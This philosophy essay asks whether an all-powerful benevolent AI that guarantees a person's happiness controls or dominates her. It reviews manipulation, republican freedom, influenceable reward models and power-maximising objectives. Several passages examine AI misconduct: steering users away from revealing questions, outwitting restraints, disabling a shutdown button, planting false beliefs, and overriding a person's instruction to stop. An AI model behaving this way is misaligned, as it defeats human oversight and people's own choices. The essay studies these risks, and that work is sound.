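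Even a single correct answer might not give the AI permission. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), David Enoch distinguishes two things that people value as autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say over one's own affairs, and non-alienation is living in a way that fits one's deepest commitments. Enoch argues that what a person would have agreed to can matter for non-alienation but not for sovereignty, which requires that she actually agree.

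This explains why doctors may reasonably ask what an unconscious patient would have wanted. The patient can't exercise his sovereignty at the moment, but they can at least avoid treating him in a way he would find alien. Joan, however, is awake and in the next room, so if a neighbour takes her car because she would have said yes, she can fairly object that he didn't ask her.

### Not by my own standards

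If the AI can ask Joan about the cure, it can also ask her what she counts as manipulation. A commenter on Byrnes's post thought this would work well enough in practice. You would tell an honest, obedient AI not to manipulate you by your own standards, and to report borderline cases so that you could decide.

He gave the example of an AI that is fond of pink ponies. It might admit that it keeps describing possible futures in ways that make the ponies sound wonderful, and you could allow this or tell it to stop. If it never lies when you question it, you have plenty of chances to avoid a future you would hate. If you still end up with many ponies, you presumably like ponies. He also thought that if an honest and obedient AI talks you into a universe full of hedonium, you must like the idea a lot.

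His opponent said he sees a great deal of manipulation when reading the story, but might see none if he lived inside it, after long exposure to an AI that looks for the most effective methods he won't object to. Human beings are complicated enough that someone who fully understands a person can nudge them in all sorts of ways, and this weakness is hard to repair.

Honesty might not help, because honest answers protect you only if you ask the right questions. The opponent said he would turn off an AI that made the confession about the ponies. An AI that wanted ponies would therefore have a reason to steer him away from asking, or to get someone more relaxed to ask instead. It could even change its plans in advance so that the true answer sounded harmless.

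The first commenter replied that this assumed an AI working against a manipulation detector, whereas he meant one that sincerely wanted not to manipulate anyone and would use all its intelligence to avoid doing so. To get round its own detector, such an AI would have to fool itself. He admitted that this might be possible, and that it would be hard to train an AI to care about non-manipulation more than anything else. The exchange made him favour AIs that follow instructions more, relative to AIs that pursue good outcomes on their own judgement.

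The outcome of this dispute depends on which of the AI's aims comes first. If keeping to Joan's standards comes first, the AI will sometimes have to leave her at 4, so it can't promise never to fail. If her happiness comes first and is certain, the AI may have to change her standards too. It could do this openly, through sound arguments about what manipulation is, and she might come to agree that the rewiring had never been manipulation.

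Joan could try to prevent this by fixing her standards at the start. Max Harms, an AI researcher whose proposal Byrnes discusses, suggested as a stopgap that an AI should avoid changing people's values from what they would have been if it had done nothing. It could tell you that a shop is closed, because that changes only your plans, but it shouldn't change how much you care about pigs by telling you intense stories about their suffering. Harms doesn't like that an AI following this rule would be wary even of discussing the history of philosophy.

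Joan would lose a lot too. Before the AI arrived, she believed almost anything from anyone who sounded like her father. If the AI must respect the standards she had then, it must respect standards that would have let her accept the tailored message without question. If it may first teach her to be more careful, it has to choose the lessons, and she will judge them by standards they helped to form.

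## Is living in the power of a kind AI already a loss of freedom?

Joan can set rules for the AI, but they last only as long as it is willing to keep them. According to one tradition in political philosophy, this dependence already makes her unfree, even if the AI keeps every rule, cures her illness and never interferes with her brain.

### Having no master

The tradition is called republicanism (unrelated to the American party) and goes back to ancient Rome. Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that the Romans used the word *dominatio* for a slave's dependence on a master's will, however much latitude the master allowed. A free person could choose as she wished, whatever other people wanted her to do.

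On the rival view, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a slave whose well-meaning master mostly leaves him alone. On this view, the slave has a good deal of freedom, and he gains more as he gets better at reading his master's moods and staying out of trouble. Republicans reply that he is better off but no freer, because the master could still whip him at any time.

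In a 1997 book, Pettit wrote that one party dominates another when it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other could make. Power is arbitrary in this sense when the person subject to it doesn't control it. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only if she gives a day's notice. If she begs for it that evening and he refuses, he interferes with her choice but doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions. He would dominate her if he kept the key for a week, even if he did so because he thought it would do her good.

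Pettit defines interference broadly, to include removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it through deception or manipulation, and threatening to do any of these. On this definition, the tailored message interferes with Joan's choices, while the honest argument doesn't. But domination requires only the power to interfere, which the AI has over Joan in all four cases and would have even if it did nothing.

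Suppose Joan could become a nurse, keep bees or teach, and the AI could want her to do any of the three, which makes nine combinations of her wish and the AI's. If the AI always gets its way, she does what she wants only in the three combinations where they agree. Now suppose the AI always adopts her wish as its own. Then only those three combinations occur, and she never meets an obstacle. Anyone who equates freedom with the absence of interference will call her free. Republican philosophers will say that she has only the AI's permission, because it would have stopped her in the other six combinations.

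### The pets of kind owners

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, computers might "decide to keep us as pets." In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) uses Pettit's theory to argue that even this outcome would be a disaster. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A kind master is still a master. If an AI interferes only when that is good for us, we still act as we wish only because it lets us.
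2. Power is compatible with the freedom of the people under it only if they can contest its use and check it.
3. Nobody could check a superintelligence.
4. So even a friendly superintelligence would dominate us and make us unfree.

The second step explains why a democratic government need not dominate its citizens, although it interferes with them all the time. They can argue with it, and if its reasons don't convince them, they can ultimately overthrow it. Sparrow considers an AI that asks people what they want, listens to their debates and carries out their decisions. He thinks this idea has some merit, but that listening isn't enough, because the AI could still do as it liked. In his view, power has to be "hostage to reason", so a ruler who fails to persuade people must be unable to go ahead.

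Sparrow takes the third step from other writers on superintelligence, who generally assume that a superintelligent machine could outwit any attempt to restrain it. He has no firm opinion on whether such a machine is coming, but he thinks that if there is a real risk of it, we should reconsider doing AI research at all. Joan's AI is stipulated to be able to do anything, so the third step is true in her case.

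Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test". Free citizens can look each other in the eye, however rich or poor they are, because none has to grovel to another. Sparrow thinks people would fail this test with a superintelligence, because they would pander to it in case it turned against them, much as dogs and cats work to please us so that we will feed them.

This fits Joan's AI less well. A slave flatters his master to avoid a beating, but Joan's happiness will end up at 8 whether she flatters the AI or smashes the computer. However, the guarantee is only that she will be happy, and the AI decides how. If she badly wants the cure and dreads the rewiring, she has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

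### An AI that could never turn on us

The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI guaranteed never to act against us. He admits that such an AI, which never harms us because it never wants to, pushes republican intuitions about liberty to their limits. He still holds that we would be unfree, because the AI could "eat" us if it wanted to. To leave us free, it would have to be *unable* to act against our interests, presumably because it was designed so that it could never want to. In Joan's case, the six unwelcome combinations would have to be impossible, not just never come up.

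Pettit draws a similar line. As Simpson (2017) reports in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Pettit counts a restraint inside a powerful person's own mind only if it disables him, as a phobia does. A man who can't bring himself to touch a spider can't put one in your bed, whereas a man who only thinks it would be wrong might change his mind.

The thought experiment leaves open which of these men the AI resembles. The AI aims at people's happiness for their sake and never fails, but this might only describe what it will do, much as some people will in fact never steal, in which case it doesn't meet Sparrow's condition. Or benevolence might be so basic to the AI that it could not become malicious without ceasing to be the same AI, and then it seems to meet the condition. Sparrow wonders whether something with such limits on its desires would count as an agent. Luck (2024) replies in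 *Freedom, AI and God* that you are presumably incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and you are still an agent.

Even on the second reading, the AI can still overrule Joan, though it can't be unkind. Pettit's 1997 account requires power to track people's interests as *they* judge them, and an AI that aims at Joan's happiness may want her to be a nurse when she wants to keep bees. It would then interfere because it is benevolent. Under a whatever-you-do guarantee, it will also always overrule the choice to stay at 4. So unfailing kindness removes the danger that the AI will eat her, but it doesn't end the domination. For that, the AI would have to be unable to override her decisions, and stipulating that it is benevolent doesn't imply this.

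### Would God dominate us too?

Luck doesn't dispute that a friendly AI would dominate us, but he asks whether that would be so bad. He applies Sparrow's argument to God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow him or face him as an equal. So if Sparrow is right, we should hope that God doesn't exist. Some people would accept this, but many hope that he does, including some who don't believe in him. Luck thinks those who hope God exists should give up the premise that we ought to want complete freedom.

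Luck compares two futures in which technology from a friendly AI has made humanity decadent and fearful, and people decide to attack alien civilisations before the aliens can attack them. In one future, the AI can't act against humanity's interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, it can act against them, and it stops the attack. The second future is better, although its people are less free. He concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as we can have under a ruler that interferes only when interfering is right.

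The example is persuasive, but the AI in it protects the aliens, while Joan's unhappiness threatens only Joan. Luck's other example, which he takes from the philosopher Anca Gheaus, is closer to her case. Parents dominate their children, and a society that removed this power completely would also deprive children of care and intimacy. Luck concedes that adults aren't vulnerable in the way children are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that family life can be valuable as a whole even if some parts of it aren't. Laws on children's rights reduced parents' arbitrary power and left children better off. Similarly, Joan's cure would be just as good if she had been able to veto it.

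### Three kind masters

Simpson raises the more general problem that republican freedom may be impossible for anyone. He imagines a slave with three masters. Any two of them could overpower him, but none could do it alone. All three are kind and don't want to interfere. The slave does as he likes, but only because they let him, so by republican standards they dominate him.

Everybody is in roughly this position. If Joan's town has 5,000 other adults, they form about 12.5 million pairs, and many of those pairs could overpower her. The state can protect her, but then somebody has to be able to restrain the state. Pettit gives that job to the people, who can combine to resist a bad government. Simpson replies that the same people can also combine against Joan. In the end only their consciences stop them, and Pettit doesn't accept that kind of restraint. Simpson concludes that freedom has to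 be compatible with relying on other people's virtue. If he is right, the AI's virtue might be enough for freedom too.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, answer with the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening, past the homes of many people who could attack her in pairs. They argue that most of these pairs have no power to interfere with her, because two neighbours who both want to attack her can't do it together unless each knows what the other wants and they have some shared plan, such as a place to meet. But the white customers of a café in the American South a century ago did dominate a black customer if they all knew that they would back whoever told him to leave, even if nobody said a word.

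This is a fairly good answer about neighbours, but it doesn't apply to the AI, which needs no accomplice or meeting place. Lovett and Pettit say explicitly that benevolence doesn't stop a powerful agent from dominating people, however unlikely it makes interference. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, thinks that republican freedom may be possible, but that its demand for protection is too vague for a definite verdict. The vagueness matters for the jogger, who has some protection and may wonder whether it is enough, but not for Joan, who has none.

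Another objection, which William Paley may have been the first to make, in 1785, is that "non-domination" is just an obscure name for being safe from interference. Joan is perfectly safe from malicious interference, so on this view she has lost no freedom, at least as long as the AI leaves her choices alone. Pettit answers that a very kind master can also make his slaves safe, but the aim should be to reduce his power over them rather than to make him kinder. People who don't already share the republican intuition may find this unconvincing. Simpson thinks the debate risks a standoff over emphasis. "She will not interfere, but she could" and "She could interfere, but she will not" describe the same person, but the first sounds like a complaint and the second like reassurance.

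### Unfree or inferior?

Niko Kolodny offers a different explanation of what is wrong with having a kind master. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that much of our political thinking comes from a wish not to be anyone's inferior. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), he calls the concern with domination an "unstable amalgam" of two other concerns, a desire for protection from invasion and an objection to social hierarchy. A kind master's slave may never suffer an invasion, but he is still the master's inferior.

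This seems to fit Joan, who has nothing to fear from the AI and may still resent its position above her. But Kolodny also holds that only natural individuals can be one another's superiors and inferiors. A company can't be anybody's superior, for example, though its managing director can. If the same is true of an AI, Joan has no complaint of this kind against it, though she might have one against anybody who gives it orders. Kolodny was discussing collectives and artificial persons, not superintelligent machines, and an AI that talks to Joan, plans for her and looks after her seems much more like a superior than a company does. Anyone using his theory against the AI would have to argue for extending it to machines.

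The two theories also disagree about an AI that keeps itself secret. Pettit thinks someone can be dominated without ever finding out. As he reads Kolodny, subordination exists only if the people involved are aware of the difference in power. So if Joan never learns that the AI exists, it dominates her but doesn't subordinate her. Harris's example of the secretly cancelled passport favours Pettit, since the passport's owner seems to have lost something without knowing it, while it is harder to say that he now ranks lower in a hierarchy he doesn't know about.

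### Power over an untouched mind

Suppose the AI watches Joan for fifty years and never acts. On the republican view of freedom, it has dominated her the whole time, even though it has never controlled her mind.

The republican objection therefore identifies a possible wrong, but it doesn't support line 5 of the argument, that the AI's help is mind control. It also can't explain why the rewiring is worse than the cure, because the AI is equally powerful in both cases. It does explain why someone might accept the cure gratefully and still feel uneasy about where it came from.

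The idle AI resembles Black, who never needed to intervene and so, Frankfurt thought, made no difference to Jones's responsibility. Republicans think that idle power makes a great difference to freedom. Both can be right, because whether Jones deserves blame depends on why he did what he did, and Black played no part in that, while his freedom in the republican sense depends on what would have happened if somebody's wishes had been different.

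Lovett and Pettit argue that a free person must stay protected even if her own wishes change and, more importantly, even if the wishes of anyone with power over her change. Jones has neither protection, because Black would have stopped him if Jones had been about to choose differently or if Black had wanted a different choice. Law-abiding people under the God Machine are in much the same position, since they deserve credit for their kindness but couldn't stop the machine if its purposes changed.

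People often deserve full credit for what they do while living under someone else's power. A tenant whose landlord can evict her without notice may plant a beautiful garden and deserve all the credit for it, because he did none of the work, but she could still reasonably want a lease that limits his power to evict her.

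## Could an all-powerful AI help people without controlling them?

A lease limits a landlord's power because a court can enforce it. Nobody could enforce a limit on Joan's AI, so the AI would have to choose to keep any limit on its power. The simplest limit would be to leave her alone, but an AI that can do anything and foresees everything can't leave her alone in the way her neighbours can.

### No neutral option

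Nobody thinks Joan's neighbours chose her illness for her by not curing it, because they don't know how to and have jobs and children of their own. The AI could cure her without giving anything up or neglecting anybody else, and it knows exactly what will happen if it doesn't. If it does nothing, Joan spends the year at 4 because the AI considered every year she might have had and left that one in place.

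Unlimited power removes most of the excuses people give for how they use power. A ruler who spies on his subjects may say that they would otherwise rebel, and one who lets a village starve may say that the roads were blocked. An all-powerful AI can't use either excuse. It also can't avoid responsibility by handing the decision to Joan's sister or a committee of doctors, since it knows what each of them would decide. Its only remaining excuse for not helping is that helping would be wrong. Theologians face the same difficulty in the problem of evil, because a God who could prevent suffering but doesn't would seem to need a reason.

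One reply is that allowing something differs morally from causing it. If a thief robs Joan while the AI looks on, the AI allowed the robbery but the thief caused it. Most people also think it is worse to push a man into a river than to fail to pull him out. But part of the reason seems to be that a rescue usually requires some sacrifice from the rescuer, even if it is small. A man who could save a drowning stranger just by blinking, and chose not to, would have very little excuse.

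The reply works better against the charge of control than against the charge of neglect. If the AI does nothing, an infection and a pile of bills determine Joan's mood, as they did before the AI existed. That may be heartless, but it isn't mind control. The reply fails, though, if the AI does nothing *because* of how that will affect her mind. Suppose it foresees that her sister will call on Thursday and make her cry, and that crying will do her so much good that she reaches 8 by the weekend. It could block the call, but it lets it through for the sake of that result. On Friday it foresees a call that would set her back, and blocks it. The AI is steering her on both days, even though it does nothing on Thursday.

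So doing nothing is neutral only if the AI doesn't choose it for its effect on her mind. People have proposed several restraints that would make an AI's actions depend less on what it foresees about people's minds. Six of them would treat the four cases roughly as follows.

| Restraint on the AI | Rewiring | Tailored message | Honest argument | Better world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improve the world's rules, then leave people alone | Only as a law for everyone | No | Only if addressed to everyone | Yes, for everyone |
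| Ignore small differences in happiness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Don't predict people's choices | Yes | No | Yes, without knowing the result | Yes |
| Inform people without caring what they conclude | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Keep people's values as they would have been without the AI | No | No | Probably not | Doubtful |
| Move people only towards what they would conclude after long reflection | Depends on the result | Depends on the result | Depends on the result | Depends on the result |

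### Better rules and no meddling

*Free to Optimize* takes its solution from the law. Yudkowsky writes that the usual reason for following precedent is predictability, since people can sign contracts and make plans only if they know how the courts will rule. On this view, the law is meant to give people a stable setting in which to improve their own lives, rather than to make the world perfect. A superintelligence could help in the same way, by improving the world's rules and then leaving them as fixed as gravity. People have learned to build aeroplanes that fly because they know that gravity makes no exceptions.

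One such rule might be that no infection lasts longer than a week. Joan would recover along with everyone else, and she could plan around the rule. The AI couldn't write to her in her father's voice, because that would be an intervention for one person. A commenter on the essay pointed out that judges who know a ruling will bind later courts have a reason to look for a good rule, even when the more likeable party is in the wrong. An AI that could help Joan only through a rule for everybody would likewise have to consider how the rule affects other people.

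Another commenter doubted that the rules could stay simple. "Infection", "debt" and "cruelty" are everyday ideas with no simple physical definition, so something intelligent would have to apply them, and people might end up living under an alien mind after all. Yudkowsky answered that people can predict judges, whose thinking is also complicated, because people and judges think in similar ways. He conceded that present legal systems do badly by this standard, and proposed that the whole law be short enough for one person to read in a month.

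Simple rules can still allow mind control. The rule "Every brain returns to 8 overnight" is stable, easy to understand and the same for everyone, but following it would mean rewiring people's brains. So there must also be a limit on what the rules can cover.

The AI's foresight could also let it control Joan through its choice of rules. Suppose the rules leave 40 minor two-way choices open, such as whether fevers break by day or by night. That makes about 1.1 trillion possible sets of rules. The AI knows how Joan's life would go under each, so it could pick one under which she happens to marry the man it has in mind, without needing to intervene afterwards. To avoid this, it has to choose the rules for general reasons, without regard to how they turn out for Joan in particular. But then nothing guarantees that she will be happy, because even if she is healthy by Sunday, she might spend the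 next ten years quarrelling with her sister.

### Small differences add up

Human helpers leave you some control over outcomes without trying to, because, as *Free to Optimize* points out, they are unlikely to have exploited every link between your actions and the results. An AI would have to leave people that control on purpose, for example by ignoring any difference of 0.1 or less in Joan's happiness.

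This wouldn't rule out any of the four methods, since each raises Joan by 4 points. It limits how often the AI interferes but not how it interferes.

It also conflicts with the guarantee, because small losses add up. Suppose Joan is well and out of debt, with her happiness at 8. Over the years she makes 40 choices that each lower it by 0.1, such as taking a slightly duller job or letting a friendship lapse. She is then back at 4, though no single choice gave the AI a reason to act. If the AI tracks the total instead, it will eventually step in, and from then on even her smallest choices may make it intervene again.

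The AI could compromise by guaranteeing that Joan's happiness never falls below 7 and leaving everything above that to her. She would have far more say than under an AI that held her at exactly 8. But the guarantee would hold whatever she did, so it would still stop her from being wretched at a friend's funeral.

### An AI that looks away

In *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?*, one commenter imagined a benevolent AI that limits its own ability to predict people, because the feeling that their choices are "predetermined" upsets them. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, imagine testing how well an AI can predict a person's future choices. They suggest that above a certain accuracy, for example 30%, one could say that the AI has pre-empted her agency. That figure can't be a general standard, since anybody can predict a choice between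 two things half the time by tossing a coin. Close relatives can also predict some choices accurately, as when Joan's sister knows that Joan always orders the fish.

Still, if the AI didn't know Joan well, it couldn't use methods that depend on that knowledge, such as fitting a message to her weak spots or picking five truths out of a thousand for their effect on her. It could tell her what it believed and wait to see what she made of it, as a friend would.

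But an AI that can't foresee Joan's choices could still use the crudest method, which is to rewire her mood. It would need to understand her brain, but it wouldn't need to know what she will choose. If it must also guarantee her happiness, it has to rely on methods that work whatever she chooses, so this restraint could push it towards rewiring.

An AI that avoids finding out how people will act on its help can be careless rather than respectful, like a doctor who avoids finding out whether his patient will take the tablets with whisky. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* considers a similar idea, an AI that is bad at manipulating people even if it wants to, like a brilliant engineer with no social sense. Byrnes doubts that this would last in a very capable AI, and compares it to damming a river that eventually finds its way to the sea.

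Removing the AI's ability to forecast is also a drastic way to prevent the misuse of its forecasts, since an AI with slack can make forecasts without acting on them.

### Explaining without caring about the answer

The AI could instead give people relevant information and have no view on what they end up wanting. It would be like a librarian who hands over a book without minding what the reader does next, whereas a missionary may hand over the same book and does mind. Byrnes grants that this matches ordinary intuitions about manipulation well, but he objects that good explainers care whether they are understood. He wants AI to help people understand the dangers of AI itself by behaving like a "disagreeable nerd" who notices where people are confused and works out how to correct the confusion. An AI that does this is trying to change people's beliefs, and since what people want depends partly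 on what they believe, it will change their desires too.

This shows that a good teacher can't be indifferent to everything the listener thinks, but good doctors manage a narrower kind of indifference. Suppose Joan needs an operation that succeeds 80% of the time, and she thinks the figure is 50%. Her doctor corrects her, which makes her more likely to agree. If she had thought it was 95%, he would have corrected that too, although it would have made her more likely to refuse. He cares whether she understands the odds and leaves the decision to her. Someone who was just trying to sell her the operation would correct her only if her estimate was too low.

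Byrnes might reply that this works for a single number, but most explanations involve hundreds of choices about what to stress. Human doctors can't check all of those choices for bias, but an all-powerful AI could, by asking whether it would have explained the matter the same way if a clear understanding had led Joan to the opposite decision.

The harder problem is that this AI's whole aim is Joan's happiness. If happiness is satisfaction with life, the AI can't care whether she is happy without caring what she concludes about her life. It could instead care about her health and money and let her judge her life for herself, much as a water engineer cares that the water is clean without planning what people do after drinking it. But then it couldn't guarantee that she would be satisfied.

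### What Joan would have wanted anyway

Max Harms's stopgap rule is that an AI should keep people's values as they would have been if it had done nothing. This also restricts honest argument. Byrnes thinks the rule is worse than Harms admits, because even plain facts can change what a person wants, though Byrnes later added that he may have overstated this. If Joan learns that her sister gave up a career to nurse their mother, she may stop wanting to outdo her sister and start wanting to apologise. If the rule counts this as a change in her values, the AI can't tell her what her sister did.

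The better world also has a problem, because a year of good health changes people. Joan may treasure quiet evenings while she is ill and want to go dancing once she is well. An AI that had to keep her values as they would have been if she had stayed ill could refuse to cure her. Or it could cure her and then alter her brain so that she still wanted quiet evenings, but that would itself be a way of influencing her.

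The meaning of "doing nothing" is also unclear. If the AI has been treating Joan for ten years and does nothing from today, she loses her medicine. If the rule instead refers to a world in which the AI never existed, the AI has to work out how Joan would have turned out there and hold her to the values she would have had, instead of the ones she has now.

### Whose preferences count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of this problem. Common ways of training AI assume that a person's preferences are fixed, but in this model they can change, and the AI can change them. Let *θ* stand for a person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let *R(θ, a)* be the score that someone in that state gives to the AI's action *a*. (The full model also includes the state of the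 world.) Since the AI's actions can change *θ*, somebody has to decide which state of mind to use when scoring them.

In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob as he is scores this at −100. Seeing the material turns him into a believer, who scores it at +100. If the AI stops, he goes back to normal. The total for showing it to him three times depends on who is judging:

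- Bob as he is each time: −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.
- The original Bob: −100 − 100 − 100 = −300.
- The converted Bob: 100 + 100 + 100 = 300.

An AI that adds up Bob's scores as he goes along will convert him if it has at least three turns, and an AI that judges by his final opinion will convert him even if it has only one. Judging by his original opinion protects him, but only if the AI meets him before he becomes a believer. If he already believes, the AI will keep him a believer and convert him again if he ever recovers.

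Acting on a person's original opinion can also turn out badly for them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An AI that served his original wish would persuade him to become a poet and keep him in that life even though it made him miserable.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI and conclude that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples show that each of the eight has at least one weakness, but don't prove that no objective could work. They claim only that a straightforward solution may not exist. They also point out that people generally manage to help each other acceptably without a complete theory of how to do it.

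The most cautious of the eight allows the AI to act only if its plan is "unambiguously desirable". Every state of mind the person could end up in must rate the plan at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. If *EU(θ, π)* is the total score that someone in state *θ* expects from plan *π*, the condition is

*EU(θ, π)* ≥ *EU(θ, nothing)* for every reachable *θ*.

When several plans pass, the AI must pick one that it couldn't improve for one state of mind without making it worse for another. Suppose that three possible versions of Joan score the AI's plans like this:

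| Who is judging | Doing nothing | Rewiring | Cure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joan as she is | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Joan after the rewiring | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Joan after converting to a faith that forbids medicine | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Without the convert, the cure passes and the rewiring fails, which is the result most people would want. If the AI could turn Joan into the convert, the cure fails too, even if the AI doesn't intend to do so. A weak AI can produce only a few versions of Joan, so the condition still allows it to help in some ways. An all-powerful AI could produce any version of her, including one who would object to whatever it planned, so it could pass only by doing nothing. The condition would therefore prevent it from curing anybody, although a rule that becomes stricter as an AI becomes stronger has some appeal as a safety measure.

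Carroll and colleagues also noticed that changing the story behind an example, but not its mathematical structure, can make the same influence seem desirable. If the example involved piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, and a boy who hated them at first and later loved them instead of Bob, many parents would see nothing wrong, even with the scores still at −100 and +100. So a rule based only on the scores can't separate help from manipulation. The difference must lie in something the scores leave out, such as the boy having learned to play the piano while Bob learned only falsehoods.

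### The Joan who has thought it over

The AI could judge every influence on Joan by what she would conclude after long reflection, instead of choosing between her earlier and later preferences. Carroll and colleagues include a version of this among the eight approaches they consider, in which the AI judges everything by one privileged set of preferences. They have no objection if the designers choose a set that leads to good behaviour, but they think choosing such a set is hard in complex settings.

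Byrnes wonders whether reflection defines manipulation or just gives the AI a different goal. He also asks whether such an AI would still accept correction from people as they are now. If Joan tells it to stop, but it knows that after thinking for a thousand years she would tell it to carry on, it has a reason to ignore her.

The standard also covers only where Joan ends up, not how she gets there. Suppose long reflection would lead her to see that the comparison with her sister was never fair. The AI would then move her in the right direction whether it argued with her, imitated her father or operated on her brain. Ruling out the last two requires a separate rule about means.

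If an AI follows the conclusions people reach on reflection, it will make them happy only if those conclusions happen to allow it. Joan might conclude that she had treated her sister badly and ought to spend a year at a happiness level of 5 because of it. The AI would then leave her at 5.

### Power instead of happiness

Byrnes searched several other technical proposals for a way to distinguish counsel from manipulation. One defines an agent as something whose ends are easier to predict than its means. That doesn't help, because a man brainwashed into wanting paperclips still counts as an agent if he pursues them with ingenious plans. Another would keep the AI's impact on the world small, but good advice can change a life as much as brainwashing can.

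Byrnes also considers an AI that learns people's own sense of which conversations are good or bad. His worry about an AI that slowly shifts people's norms applies here too. Such an AI might not notice that it was manipulating anyone, just as people who learn to influence others usually think of this as inspiration or leadership rather than manipulation.

Some researchers avoid the word altogether and ask how much people are able to do. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI that tries to increase human power, meaning people's ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. The AI forms no beliefs about which goals anybody actually has. Let *V(g)* be the chance that a person would reach goal *g* if she pursued it. With the settings used in their experiment, her power in bits is

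*W* = log₂ Σ *V(g)*²,

where the sum runs over all her possible goals. Someone who can be sure of reaching any one of *k* goals, and has no chance of reaching the others, has log₂ *k* bits of power. If illness and debt leave Joan only two goals that she could be sure of reaching, she has 1 bit. If the cure raises that to eight, she has 3 bits. A rewiring that changed only her mood would leave her at 1 bit, however cheerful she felt, so this AI would prefer the cure. The squaring rewards reliability. Four goals with a 50% chance each add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1, which is 0 bits, so they are worth less than two certain ones.

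Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid, where a locked door blocked a human and a robot didn't know where the human wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. They also analysed simple situations on paper and found that the AI would limit the options it offered, because people who face too many choose badly. It would sometimes check an order before obeying it, and in one model, where people made mistakes 10% of the time, it checked twice.

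In a follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive a similar measure from general principles, such as that a person's power in two unrelated areas of life should add up. When they total the measure across a population, they give the most weight to the people with the least power. They argue that an AI with this total as its only objective would tend to follow orders and accept correction without needing a separate rule for each.

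The grid is a very simple world, and the 2025 paper lists worrying side effects of the approach. The AI might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if true beliefs would make it harder for everyone to reach their goals. It would generally disable a button that destroyed it, because pressing the button would permanently end its help to people. The measure also counts a person's mental limits as obstacles. If a fear of needles keeps Joan from treatment, the AI might gain as much by removing the fear from her brain as by finding a treatment without needles, because the formula for *W* doesn't distinguish between the two.

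Mitelut and colleagues argue that AI systems built to do what people intend will gradually simplify what people intend, because simple wishes are easier to satisfy. They would therefore give the AI a separate aim of preserving agency, which they measure by the value of the options a person will still have. Simply adding up those values would let a large gain in one option make up for the loss of another, so they apply a penalty factor to any option whose value has fallen.

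As written, their formula can count a plan as an improvement even when it removes most of a person's options. Suppose nursing, beekeeping and teaching are worth 3 each to Joan, for a total of 9. The AI then raises nursing to 10 and makes the other two impossible, so each is worth 0. Multiplying 0 by a penalty factor still gives 0, so the new total is 10, which is higher than before. A penalty based on the size of the loss would work better. If the AI subtracted twice the 6 that Joan had lost, the total would be 10 − 12 = −2.

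If the AI's only goal is to give Joan power rather than happiness, she can use her 3 bits to make herself miserable once she is cured. The AI has no reason to stop her unless she is also giving up future options.

### What is left of the guarantee

The restraints conflict with the guarantee. Even an all-powerful AI couldn't make Joan certain to reach 8 whatever she chooses and also leave her free to stay at 4 by refusing help, because the two contradict each other.

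The AI could still succeed without overriding anyone if everyone happened to accept its help. For example, it might leave the cure on Joan's table, foreseeing that she will take it. This may well work for Joan, but it is very unlikely to work for everyone. If one person in a thousand would never accept help, then in a world of 8 billion people, 8 million would go without it. The AI could avoid this only by changing those people or by making sure that nobody like them was ever born.

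The AI can guarantee anything that doesn't depend on the decisions of the people it is helping. It can make sure that the cure works, that the offer stays open for as long as Joan wants, and that nobody else can take it away. A surgeon with a perfect record offers the same kind of certainty, because her operations always succeed but she operates only on patients who choose to come to her.

The drawback is that some people will stay unhappy when the AI could easily have helped them. Joan might have the cure available for thirty years, stay at 4, and die without using it. But the AI would have an excuse that it lacked when it simply did nothing, because she told it not to help.

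How far a person's refusal excuses the AI for not helping depends on how well they understand what they are refusing. A delirious patient who pushes the cup away doesn't understand the choice well enough for the refusal to count, and neither does a two-year-old who spits out the medicine. The AI would still have to decide for them, as nurses and parents do now.
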